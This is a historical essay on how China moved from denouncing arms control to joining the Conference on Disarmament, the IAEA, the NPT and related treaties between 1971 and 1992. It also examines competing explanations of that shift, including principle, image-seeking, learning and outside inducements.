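# China's entry into multilateral arms control institutions, 1971 to 1992

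## The institutions China joined and what each required

Between October 1971, when the People's Republic of China took China's seat at the United Nations, and March 1992, when it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Chinese government moved in stages from denouncing arms control to taking part in it. Some stages required little more than sending a delegation and making speeches, while others imposed legal obligations. Any account of why China joined has to distinguish between the two.

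Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, their testing, their spread or their use, while disarmament means reducing or abolishing them. A ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, is arms control but not disarmament, because it removes no existing warheads. Chinese diplomats relied on this distinction throughout the period. The Chinese government said in a 1974 declaration, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1974), that it had always stood for "the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons". The statement that China filed with its NPT accession eighteen years later, which appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc. for 1992* (1992), uses the same phrase at its start.

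Vertical proliferation is the growth of existing nuclear arsenals, and horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. The NPT mostly addresses horizontal proliferation, which helps explain why China, with a small arsenal and two heavily armed rivals, could regard the treaty as one-sided.

### The First Committee and the Conference on Disarmament

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly debates disarmament and international security every autumn. Every UN member has one vote, and resolutions pass by majority but are not binding. The Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva is a smaller body where states negotiate treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has no permanent organisation of its own, and its parties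 rely on the IAEA for inspections.

The Conference on Disarmament (CD), called the Committee on Disarmament until 1984, grew out of the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978. Its rules of procedure, issued in March 1979, opened membership to the five nuclear-weapon states and thirty-five others (Committee on Disarmament 1979). The rules already listed China as a member, so it could take its seat without a vote. *Relevant International Organizations and Conferences* (2008), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates China's entry to 1980.

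Under Rule 18, the Committee conducts its work and adopts its decisions by consensus, which in practice means that a proposal passes if no member objects. The rule covers procedure as well as treaty texts, so one delegation can stop a negotiation before it starts by blocking the yearly agenda or a working group's mandate. This made joining much less risky for China, which had stayed out of such talks. No majority could commit it to something it disliked, and its objection counted as much as an American or Soviet one. Two other rules helped by letting a delegation record its dissent without blocking anything. Any member could raise any relevant subject at a plenary meeting, and even a report that every member had approved had to reflect all their positions faithfully.

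The Committee's predecessor had two permanent co-chairmen, one American and one Soviet, which made it unappealing to a Chinese government that accused the superpowers of seeking nuclear hegemony. From January 1979 the chair passed to a different member each month of the session, in English alphabetical order. China was ninth on the list, so its turn came soon after it took its seat. The Committee kept both consensus and the monthly rotation when it became the Conference on Disarmament in 1984. In 1990 the Conference set each presidency at four working weeks of a twenty-four-week session. This made six presidents a year, so each of the roughly forty members had a turn about every seven years.

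States outside the Committee had reserved seats at plenary meetings, and they could submit written proposals on matters under negotiation and join the discussion of them. Membership added a veto, a turn as chair and a regular place in the working groups. It imposed no duty concerning weapons, and a member could negotiate an agreement for a decade and then decline to sign it.

### What the IAEA asks of its members

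Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks nuclear material and plants. Where safeguards apply, Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to account for the material. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board then reports the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

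Joining the International Atomic Energy Agency does not by itself subject a state to safeguards or inspections. These apply only to projects for which a state has sought the agency's help, arrangements between states that ask the agency to monitor them, and any other activities a state volunteers.

The duties of ordinary membership are modest. A member must pay its share of the budget and carry out its obligations under the Statute in good faith. It should also supply any information that it judges would be helpful. A state two years behind with its dues loses its vote, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds majority. The Statute does not oblige a member to stop making nuclear weapons, join the NPT, or require safeguards on the reactors and materials it sells abroad on its own account. By the time China joined, a member could leave by giving written notice.

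In return, a member gets a vote and becomes eligible for technical assistance. A member with a large enough nuclear industry also gets a seat on the Board of Governors, because the outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* show that China has been on the Board continuously since it joined the agency in 1984.

China later volunteered for safeguards, in an agreement it negotiated while also seeking foreign reactors. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor classes this as a voluntary offer agreement, under which a nuclear-weapon state chooses which civilian plants the IAEA may inspect.

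### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (reprinted in Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). China exploded its first device in October 1964, so it qualified, as did the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. India tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

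Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to make or receive nuclear weapons, and in Article III they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, while Article VI commits each party to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

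In this bargain, the prohibition in Article II is firmer than the promise to negotiate in Article VI. Inspectors check compliance with Article II, while Article VI sets no numerical targets or deadline.

The 1967 cut-off made China a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so it faced no ceiling on its arsenal and no compulsory inspection of its plants. Its stricter duties concerned other countries. Besides Article I, these included Article III, paragraph 2, which bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Accession also gave China a veto over amendments, since Article VIII requires the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. Like any other party, China could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme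 interests.

### China's steps from 1971 to 1992

A state that signs a treaty accepts the text and commits itself not to undermine it, but is fully bound only when it ratifies, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* explains. A state that did not sign while the treaty was open for signature can accede instead, becoming legally bound in a single step. To ratify or accede, a state files a document with the depositary, the government or office that keeps the treaty's official record.

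China's steps fall into three levels of commitment. At the lowest level, a state attends talks, where it speaks and votes, but it may ignore the results. At the middle level, it belongs to a body and bears some responsibility for what that body does, because under a consensus rule a member that stays silent lets a decision through. At the highest level, it accepts a legal obligation concerning weapons or nuclear material. Although the IAEA Statute is a treaty under which members owe money, IAEA membership fits the middle level best because its duties concern the running of the agency and do not restrict a member's weapons.

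| Date | Step | What China took on | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1971 | UN seat | Debate and votes in the First Committee | Attending talks |
| Signature 21 August 1973; ratification 12 June 1974 | Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco (Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone) | No use or threat of nuclear weapons against the zone's members | Legal obligation |
| 1980 | Committee (later Conference) on Disarmament | Negotiation under the consensus rule | Belonging to a body |
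| Signature September 1981; ratification 7 April 1982 | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with Protocols I to III | Limits on undetectable fragments, mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons | Legal obligation |
| Accession 30 December 1983 | Outer Space Treaty | No nuclear weapons in orbit or on celestial bodies | Legal obligation |
| 1 January 1984 | IAEA | Dues and good faith, without inspections | Belonging to a body |
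| Accession 15 November 1984 | Biological Weapons Convention | No development, production or stockpiling of biological or toxin weapons | Legal obligation |
| Signature 10 February 1987; ratification 21 October 1988 | Protocols 2 and 3 to the Treaty of Rarotonga (South Pacific nuclear-free zone) | No use or threat of nuclear weapons against the zone's members; no tests inside it | Legal obligation |
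| Signature September 1988; entry into force 18 September 1989 | Safeguards agreement with the IAEA | Inspections at civilian plants of China's choosing | Legal obligation |
| Accession 10 January 1989 | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | Protection of civilian nuclear material in international transport | Legal obligation |
| Accession 28 February 1991 | Seabed Treaty | No weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone | Legal obligation |
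| Accession 9 March 1992 | NPT | No help to other states in acquiring nuclear weapons; safeguards on nuclear exports; talks on disarmament | Legal obligation |

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the treaties by month, and most of the exact dates come from other official records. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* gives the dates for both regional zones, and the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* gives the date for the seabed treaty. The dates for the conventional weapons, outer space and biological weapons treaties come from *China*, a country page by UNRCPD, the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific. The ministry's list differs from a depositary's record only on the physical protection convention, which it dates to February 1989, when the convention took effect for China. The IAEA records China's accession on 10 January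 that year.

Before 1971, the People's Republic of China had already accepted the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did so in July 1952, on condition that its enemies respected the protocol too. In June 1983 it acceded to the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and nuclear explosions on that continent.

China also did not move through the three levels in order. Its first new legal obligation after taking the UN seat dates from 1974, six years before it sat in the Committee on Disarmament. It joined newer agreements much faster than older ones. China signed the conventional weapons convention in the year it opened for signature, and the South Pacific protocols two months after that zone's treaty entered into force. Sixty-five governments signed the Seabed Treaty on 11 February 1971 (Hansard 1971), but China acceded twenty years later.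 It took almost seventeen years to join the Outer Space Treaty and nearly twenty-four to join the NPT. Other states had negotiated all three without Beijing. China may have disliked arms control less than it disliked treaties it had no part in drafting, or the newer agreements may have required less of it. The dates alone cannot show which explanation is right.

China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. UNRCPD lists a Chinese ratification on 18 May 1964, but that was by the government in Taipei, which then held China's seat at the UN. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies leaves the entry blank. Taipei had also signed and ratified the NPT. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office recorded that when Beijing acceded in 1992, it declared those acts illegal and void. In its 1974 declaration on Latin America,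 the Chinese government had condemned both treaties as instruments of nuclear monopoly.

Scholars and officials have explained this record in four ways. China's own account is that its principles never changed, and that it had always wanted real disarmament and rejected only arrangements that left the superpowers' arsenals intact. A more sceptical view is that China joined for the sake of its image wherever membership demanded little, and otherwise practised free-riding, benefiting from other states' restraint without accepting any itself. Others hold that membership produced learning, a change in the beliefs or aims behind China's policy, and not merely adaptation, a change in tactics alone. The fourth explanation is outside inducements, above all access to foreign reactors, which other governments made conditional on Chinese commitments.

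## China's case for staying out of superpower arms control, 1971 to 1979

In the 1970s Chinese diplomats said that they opposed the existing arms control treaties because they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In their view the United States and the Soviet Union had written those treaties to freeze their own lead. A freeze would favor the states that were ahead, and China, which had exploded its first bomb only in 1964, was far behind. The diplomats also argued that growth in the two largest arsenals drove other states to seek the bomb, so the superpowers had to act first.

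### The seat and the first speeches

On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly passed Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognised the government in Beijing as the only lawful representative of China and expelled the delegates of Chiang Kai-shek, whose government in Taipei had kept China's UN seat after losing the mainland in 1949. Beijing also gained China's permanent seat on the Security Council and its veto.

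The delegation, led by Vice Foreign Minister Qiao Guanhua (spelled Chiao Kuan-hua in documents of the time), took its seats on 15 November. The Hindu reported that in his first speech Qiao placed China in the third world and promised that it would never be a superpower, by which he meant a state that controls and bullies others. Three days later China tested a nuclear weapon. In an announcement printed in Peking Review (1971), a weekly that Beijing published for foreign readers, the government called this one of its "necessary and limited" tests and repeated its 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

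Qiao gave the full case on 24 November, when the Assembly was debating a Soviet proposal for a world disarmament conference. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's *1995th Plenary Meeting* (1971), he began by saying that the superpowers kept well over a million troops abroad and had thousands of foreign bases, while people in Vietnam, the Arab countries and southern Africa had taken up arms because others attacked them. He argued that asking all countries alike to disarm would therefore help the aggressors.

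Qiao then turned to the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the NPT, whose main idea he summarized as "Only I can have nuclear weapons; you are not allowed to have nuclear weapons." He said that as long as the two powers kept their weapons and threatened other states with them, nobody could expect those states not to build their own. In arms control terms, he was arguing that vertical proliferation causes horizontal proliferation. He presented China as an example, saying it had been compelled to develop the bomb to defend itself, break the nuclear monopoly and so bring abolition closer.

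China's complaint about the treaties had substance. When Washington and Moscow agreed the test ban in 1963, they had already tested in the atmosphere for years and remained free to test underground, while China had not yet tested a weapon. The NPT closed the list of nuclear-weapon states and set no deadline for those on it to disarm. In 1972 the two powers froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both went on adding warheads. Spain shared Beijing's impatience, and its delegate told the same meeting in November 1971 that the political will to disarm was completely lacking, above all in the countries with the largest arsenals.

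In a speech to the Assembly in April 1974, Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping made the complaint part of a wider theory. Deng (1974) divided the world into the two superpowers, the developing countries, and the developed countries in between. He called the superpowers' contest for hegemony the source of a new world war. If he was right, a treaty that regulated the contest without ending it could not make anyone much safer.

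The causal claim about proliferation is harder to accept as it stands. It holds up better as a claim about nuclear threats than about the size of the largest stockpiles. China's own history supports part of it. Mao Zedong told foreign visitors in August 1964 that some nuclear powers, especially the United States, liked to threaten other countries with atom bombs, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011). But the first Chinese device was numbered 596 for June 1959, the month Moscow refused to supply a prototype, so an unreliable ally mattered as well as a hostile power. India, which tested in 1974, had lost a border war to China in 1962 and watched China go nuclear two years later. China's arsenal was small, and deep American and Soviet cuts would not have removed it.

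### Conditions, votes and the empty place in Geneva

Qiao was open to a world disarmament conference, but he wanted it devoted to the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons and preferably attended by heads of government. Its first result should be an agreement never to use the weapons. Before it met, the United States and the Soviet Union would have to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against non-nuclear countries or nuclear-free zones. They would also have to dismantle their nuclear bases abroad and bring all their nuclear forces home. Without such terms, he said, the conference would become a permanent club for endless discussion. He asked the Assembly not to vote on the Soviet draft at that session.

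Moscow had also suggested a conference of the five nuclear powers. Qiao refused unconditionally, saying that China would "at no time" join nuclear disarmament talks held behind the backs of the non-nuclear countries and would never join the "club" of nuclear powers.

The Chinese delegation was more flexible in private negotiations than in its speeches. American diplomats reported in the U.S. State Department's *Airgram From the Mission to the United Nations* (1972) that the Chinese had negotiated the compromise wording of a new resolution on the conference. On 16 December, Huang Hua, China's permanent representative, restated the conditions and then voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously.

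China showed no such flexibility on nuclear testing. A week earlier, in the First Committee, China and Albania had cast the only votes against three resolutions on suspending tests. The Chinese delegate argued that a halt to testing meant little unless states tied it to the elimination of nuclear weapons. These votes weaken the claim that China was speaking for the third world, since no developing country outside the Soviet and Western camps voted with it.

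China also had quieter ways to disagree. It abstained on a resolution about the Middle East. When the Security Council voted on Cyprus, China's delegate was present but did not take part. The other fourteen members all voted in favour, so the decision passed without China recording even an abstention. This reticence was not entirely doctrinal. The Chinese told others that they had come to the session unprepared, and U.S. diplomats in New York saw no reason to doubt it.

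China stayed out of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, which the two superpowers co-chaired in Geneva, for the same reason. Qiao had told the Assembly that all countries, big or small, nuclear or non-nuclear, should have an equal say on disarmament, and a seat under those two chairmen hardly met that standard. France, which had its own objections to superpower arms control, also did not take its seat.

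The best reply to Qiao in the debate came from the delegate of Byelorussia, a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, who described the test ban, the NPT and the Seabed Treaty as first steps on a long and difficult road. He argued that these treaties proved divided states could agree on something. Qiao answered that twenty years of meetings and resolutions had produced empty papers while the arsenals grew. Both men described those two decades accurately, but they disagreed about whether a partial agreement makes the next one easier or gives powerful states an excuse to stop. By waiting for complete prohibition, China risked getting no agreement at all.

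### The exception: the Latin American protocol

China did sign one nuclear agreement in these years, Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Latin American governments had completed the treaty in 1967 to make their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and nuclear powers that join the protocol agree to respect that zone.

When Mexico asked China in October 1972 to sign Additional Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which established a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America, Foreign Minister Ji Pengfei at first declined. His note, dated 14 November and printed in Peking Review (1972), gave Mexico the substance of what it wanted. China would never use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone, and it would not test, make, store or deploy them there. It would also keep ships and aircraft carrying them out of Latin American waters and airspace, which the protocol did not require.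 But the preambles of the treaty and the protocol endorsed UN General Assembly resolutions on the NPT and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Since China opposed both treaties, Ji wrote, it was "in no position to sign".

China signed nine months later, with the preambles unchanged. In an attached declaration, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Series, the government insisted that its signature did not affect its stand against the two treaties. Ji had also proposed adding to the protocol the removal of all foreign military bases from Latin America and a ban on the transit of nuclear weapons. In the declaration, China instead said that all nuclear countries, and above all the superpowers, should take these steps. China had found that it could accept a text it partly disliked by stating its objections separately.

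The Tlatelolco protocol fitted China's doctrine. Non-nuclear countries had written the treaty, and the protocol placed the obligation on the nuclear powers. Qiao had demanded guarantees to nuclear-free zones among the first steps he called for in 1971. China had helped draft neither Tlatelolco nor the NPT, so its absence from negotiations cannot on its own explain why it refused other agreements. Who had written a treaty and whom it restrained mattered more.

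China's signature also embarrassed Moscow. The Soviet delegate, Roschin, had told the First Committee on 10 November 1972 that his government would respect Mexico's nuclear-free status only if the other nuclear powers did the same. He objected that the zone extended into the high seas and that the draft had not gone to all interested parties. *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists British and American signatures in the 1960s, a French one in July 1973 and a Soviet one only on 18 May 1978. China could therefore point for almost five years to a commitment that its main rival had not made.

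This required little of China, which had no forces in Latin America and had already promised not to use nuclear weapons first anywhere. The protocol made part of that promise legally binding but did not restrict China's weapons programme. On 17 June 1974, five days after ratifying it, China exploded a thermonuclear bomb in the atmosphere. Beijing's praise for the Latin American initiative was also awkward for its doctrine, because the governments behind the initiative had endorsed, in their own preamble, resolutions on the two treaties that Beijing condemned as tools of monopoly.

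### The 1978 special session

The idea of a special session on disarmament went back to a conference of non-aligned states at Belgrade in 1961, the president of the UN General Assembly said when he opened the session on 23 May 1978. In December 1976 the Assembly had agreed to hold the session, and a committee of 54 states spent more than a year preparing it, according to a print by the U.S. Congress (1978). China could accept the session more easily than the Soviet conference plan because the proposal had come from outside the two blocs and every UN member could attend.

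China attended to criticize the superpowers. Peking Review (1978) published the speech by Huang Hua, now foreign minister, under the headline "Superpower Disarmament Fraud Exposed". On 6 June the delegation submitted changes to the text under negotiation, which are listed in the UN General Assembly's *Proposed amendments to the draft Declaration* (1978). It wanted the review of the world situation to begin by stating that the superpowers' arms expansion and growing aggression were increasing the danger of war. Later in June Peking Review printed the delegation's working paper on disarmament and ran an article called "Who Should Disarm First?"

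The Assembly adopted the session's Final Document on 30 June without a vote, so China did not insist on one. The document placed a special responsibility for nuclear disarmament on the states with the largest arsenals, which was close to the Chinese position. But it also listed a halt to nuclear tests among the realistic ways forward, according to a summary by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. China had voted against such a halt in 1971.

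The session's institutional changes mattered more. The new Committee on Disarmament in Geneva worked by consensus, and its rotating chair replaced the American and Soviet co-chairs, removing China's strongest procedural objection. The session also revived the Disarmament Commission, a forum in New York where all UN members discuss disarmament without negotiating treaties. Both bodies met in 1979.

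China went to the open forum first, offering the Commission a comprehensive programme for disarmament that spring, and did not take up its place in Geneva until 1980. The delay suggests that the co-chairmanship was an obstacle but not the only one. Deng had also turned policy towards economic development at the end of 1978, and Beijing and Washington opened full diplomatic relations in January 1979. Even so, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) describes the China of the late 1970s as still outside the non-proliferation agreements, sceptical of them and somewhat hostile. The institutional reform removed an obstacle to China's entry, but it came so close to Beijing's change of course that its separate effect cannot be determined.

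### Whether the demands stayed the same

Chinese officials say that their principles stayed constant while the institutions changed. This is nearly true of China's final aim, but not of the terms on which it would take part in disarmament.

| Date | What the superpowers had to do first | What China would then do |
|---|---|---|
| July 1963 | No separate step; all states would renounce and destroy nuclear weapons together | Join a world conference of heads of government |
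| November 1971 | Promise no first use; withdraw nuclear forces and bases from abroad | Take part in a world conference on complete prohibition |
| April 1979 | Make substantial progress in destroying their nuclear weapons | Join negotiations on total destruction |
| June 1982 | Stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons; cut all types by 50 per cent | Join the other nuclear states in reductions |
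| November 2025 | Make drastic, verifiable and irreversible cuts | Join multilateral talks "when conditions are ripe" |

Qiao's conditions in 1971 called for promises and withdrawals but no reductions, after which all states would work together towards abolition. By 1979 China was demanding that the superpowers destroy a substantial part of their arsenals before it would negotiate about its own. The familiar Chinese position that the largest arsenals must shrink first is in this respect tougher than the one the delegation brought to New York.

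In another respect, China's position softened. Qiao had treated partial measures as camouflage, but the 1979 programme accepted that disarmament could proceed in stages, counted cuts by two countries as progress, and foresaw China negotiating alongside the other nuclear states. In 1982 Huang Hua put a number on the condition, so outsiders could check for the first time whether the superpowers had met it.

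Even China's final aim had not always been so clear. In 1963 the Chinese government proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons. Less than four months later, in a November open letter to the Soviet leadership quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it wrote that socialist countries had to "get and maintain nuclear superiority". Beijing began to denounce nuclear superiority as such only once it regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy.

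Deng offered another version in February 1979. He told a group of journalists from India, which had tested a nuclear device five years earlier, that the nuclear powers had no right to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons unless they either committed themselves to destroying their own or guaranteed not to use them first. The guarantee is far less demanding than abolition, and China had given it in 1964. Under Deng's formula, China could therefore object to new nuclear states, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not.

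### The objection that principle protected the bomb

The doctrine suited a country that was still developing its weapons. Between November 1971 and September 1979 China carried out fifteen nuclear tests, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count. At least eleven took place in the atmosphere, including a bomb of about four megatons in November 1976. The Partial Test Ban Treaty would have prohibited all eleven. China had known how to test underground since 1969, so it could have moved all its tests underground, at some cost, if it had wanted to respect the treaty without joining it.

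Qiao accused the superpowers of proposing only measures that preserved their own advantages, but his own demands also required no change from China. China had no nuclear bases abroad to dismantle, and it had already made the promise he asked for. The United States would have had to withdraw the nuclear weapons that protected its allies in Europe and Asia.

Defenders of the Chinese position can reply that a halt to testing in 1971 would have made China's nuclear inferiority permanent while leaving thousands of warheads available for use against it. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it is an argument from security, and any nuclear state with a weaker arsenal than its rivals could make it, including one with no interest in abolition.

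The sceptic's explanation, that China cared only about its freedom to build weapons, fits the NPT much less well. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state under that treaty, China could have gone on building and testing. It also had no weapons on the seabed or in orbit that the treaties on those environments would have forced it to remove. It could have signed all three in the 1970s and taken the credit. The NPT would have restricted what China could supply to other countries, but Chinese spokesmen attacked it as an instrument of monopoly. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, attributes the resistance to China's opposition to American and Soviet nuclear monopoly and its siding with the third world. That reading fits the NPT better than the sceptic's does, though self-interest is enough to explain the votes on testing.

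### The same argument in 2025

Half a century later, the Chinese government still makes many of Qiao's arguments. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper published that November by the State Council Information Office, says that nuclear threats compelled China to build the bomb and that it did so to break a monopoly. It still calls for the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons, asks the other nuclear powers to renounce first use, and objects to their stationing nuclear weapons on foreign soil. It also says that the states with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities". But while Qiao attacked both superpowers by name, the white paper's criticism of nuclear build-up is directed at "a certain country" that left two missile treaties, which can only be the United States. Its passages on nuclear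 policy do not criticize Russia.

China has since reversed some of its 1971 positions. The government now counts its support for the NPT and its signature of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests among its achievements. Although Qiao swore that China would never join the club of nuclear powers, the government takes credit for hosting a conference of the five nuclear powers in Beijing in 2019 and for coordinating the group until August 2025. The five discuss doctrine and risk but do not negotiate cuts, so China has not agreed to the kind of talks that Qiao refused.

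The claim that large arsenals cause proliferation has faded more slowly. *China: Arms Control and Disarmament* (Information Office of the State Council, 1995), published three years after China joined the NPT, still maintained that only the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons could effectively prevent their spread. In 2025 the government spoke of removing the "root causes" of proliferation by respecting each country's security concerns. The white paper's policy does not include Deng's defence of other countries' right to acquire nuclear weapons.

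The largest difference is in the condition for China's own disarmament. American and Russian warhead numbers have fallen by well over half since Huang Hua set his 50 per cent threshold in 1982. The white paper contains no threshold. It calls for further verifiable cuts, while describing openness about intentions and policies as the most important kind of transparency today, and it leaves each country to decide on its own measures. Qiao told the Assembly that China's nuclear weapons were "still in the experimental stage". The force described in 2025 is improving its early warning, its ability to penetrate missile defences and its speed of response, and Beijing will decide for itself when conditions are right to negotiate about it.

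## The view that China joined for its image and paid little: the Conference on Disarmament, 1980 to 1991

China took its seat in the Committee on Disarmament in February 1980 and joined eight arms control agreements between 1981 and 1991. Sceptics argue that these steps gave Beijing a platform, a close look at other governments' plans and a reputation for responsibility, while the obligations it accepted did not forbid anything it wanted to do.

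The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston made an early version of the argument in *China enters the arms-control arena* (1987). He described a government that had once dismissed superpower arms control as a comedy act but had reversed much of its opposition since the early 1980s. Chinese diplomats attended UN disarmament conferences more often and behaved more constructively there. Chinese commentators began to say that negotiations could reduce tension even before they produced results. Johnston attributed the change to self-interest. Washington and Moscow were bargaining over missile defences and intermediate-range missiles, both of which affected China's security, and a more prominent China was more likely to have its interests considered.

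This argument is more about influence than image, though the two are linked because other governments are more likely to listen to a state they think constructive. Later critics were harsher and described China's conduct in the 1980s as free-riding. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, has made the same charge about Chinese arms control policy in general. Gallagher (2019) reports and disputes his charge in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*.

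If China wanted credit while giving up little, we would expect it to have taken up whatever was popular and harmless, and refused whatever would have changed its weapons programmes. Its conduct in Geneva fits the second expectation better than the first.

### The first session

China told the UN Secretary-General on 10 December 1979 that it would take part in the Committee on Disarmament. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan about two weeks later, so the invasion cannot explain the decision, but it dominated China's first appearance. China's fifteen-member delegation, the largest there, arrived on 5 February 1980, led by Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Wenjin. According to the United Nations' *Final Record of the Fifty-Third Meeting* (1980), Zhang said that one superpower, plainly the Soviet Union, had made a new disarmament proposal every year of the 1970s while expanding its forces. The Soviet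 delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, interrupted twice to complain that Zhang was straying from the Committee's work. The Canadian chairman cited the rule that lets any member raise any relevant subject, and Zhang continued.

Most of the other speakers welcomed China warmly, although it had so far agreed only to attend. The chairman called it historic that all five permanent members of the Security Council now sat in multilateral disarmament talks. Mexico's delegate said that China was taking its rightful place, and the Dutch delegate called its arrival one of the few encouraging events in a worsening world.

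China took the chair in March under the monthly rotation. That month, with Ambassador Yu Peiwen presiding, the Committee set up working groups on chemical weapons, radiological weapons, security assurances to non-nuclear states and a comprehensive programme of disarmament. Yu delivered his *Statement made by the Chairman of the Committee on Disarmament* (Yu, 1980) less than two months after China joined the Committee.

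In his opening speech, Zhang made offers as well as accusations. He conceded that general disarmament was out of reach for the time being and accepted partial measures, such as bans on particular weapons, nuclear-free zones and guarantees to states without nuclear weapons. He was most specific about chemical weapons. China wanted a treaty that prohibited their use, manufacture and stockpiling, required states to destroy their existing stocks, and provided for international inspection. He asked the Committee to start drafting it without waiting for the big powers to agree among themselves.

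On nuclear weapons, he objected to most of the first steps that other countries favoured. He said a halt to production would make the existing superiority of some states permanent. He repeated China's earlier objections to a test ban without warhead cuts and to asking non-nuclear countries to renounce the bomb while the superpowers armed, but added that China did not encourage proliferation. He also opposed moving nuclear disarmament to a smaller forum of nuclear-weapon states and a few others.

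Most of what Zhang supported would have bound other countries more than China. The chemical weapons treaty was an exception, because inspectors would have had to visit Chinese factories too.

### Where the delegation worked and where it stayed away

The delegation followed up on chemical weapons within five months, submitting a working paper in June 1980 on the main contents of a convention. The special report of the Committee on Disarmament (1982) lists more than sixty documents from mid-March 1980 to the end of that year's session, and this is the only Chinese working paper among them. China tabled none on nuclear tests or nuclear disarmament in those months. It remained most constructive on chemical weapons. In 1984 Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the negotiations, counted a new Chinese proposal, along with American and Soviet ones, as a hopeful sign.

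Outer space was an easier subject for China. Early in 1985 the Conference, formerly the Committee, set up its first committee on preventing an arms race in space, and China submitted a position paper, according to a later Chinese paper published by the Federation of American Scientists (2000). The United States was then pursuing the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's ballistic missile defence programme. China had nothing comparable to give up, and an effective American or Soviet shield would have threatened the value of its small missile force before anyone else's.

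The non-aligned members of the Committee, known as the Group of 21, wanted a working group to negotiate a complete ban on nuclear testing. The United States would agree only to a discussion of verification. On 21 April 1982 the Committee accepted this limit and created a group that could examine how to check compliance with a ban, but not negotiate one. China did not block the decision, but China and France stayed away when the group met. According to a United Nations record of the 1982 session, one speaker regretted that the work had begun on a negative note, with two nuclear-weapon states withholding their participation.

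The boycott is hard to reconcile with the view that China joined for its image. The group could not restrict Chinese testing, and the countries whose cause China claimed to share had campaigned for the group. A government seeking to improve its image should have attended. China presumably judged that attending even a discussion group would mean accepting a test ban as a goal in its own right, separate from superpower cuts. It had a practical reason to be careful, since it resumed underground testing that October after a year's pause, according to the Nautilus Institute.

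By the mid-1980s, Chinese diplomats said they would join a test-ban committee if the Conference created a new one. Members could not agree on the committee's mandate until 1990, so for several years China did not have to act on the offer. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, the test-ban talks of the 1990s were the first major treaty negotiations in which China took part from beginning to end.

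China's main argument on nuclear disarmament also won it less sympathy than its speeches suggest. The Committee's 1982 report includes an unattributed view that the two largest nuclear powers must reduce their arsenals significantly before others did so "according to rational procedures and ratios". Zhang had used almost the same words two years earlier, so the view is almost certainly China's. The paragraph before it contains a similar condition, in wording that points to France. Other members replied that there was also a very grave imbalance between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, a division that put China on the same side as the superpowers.

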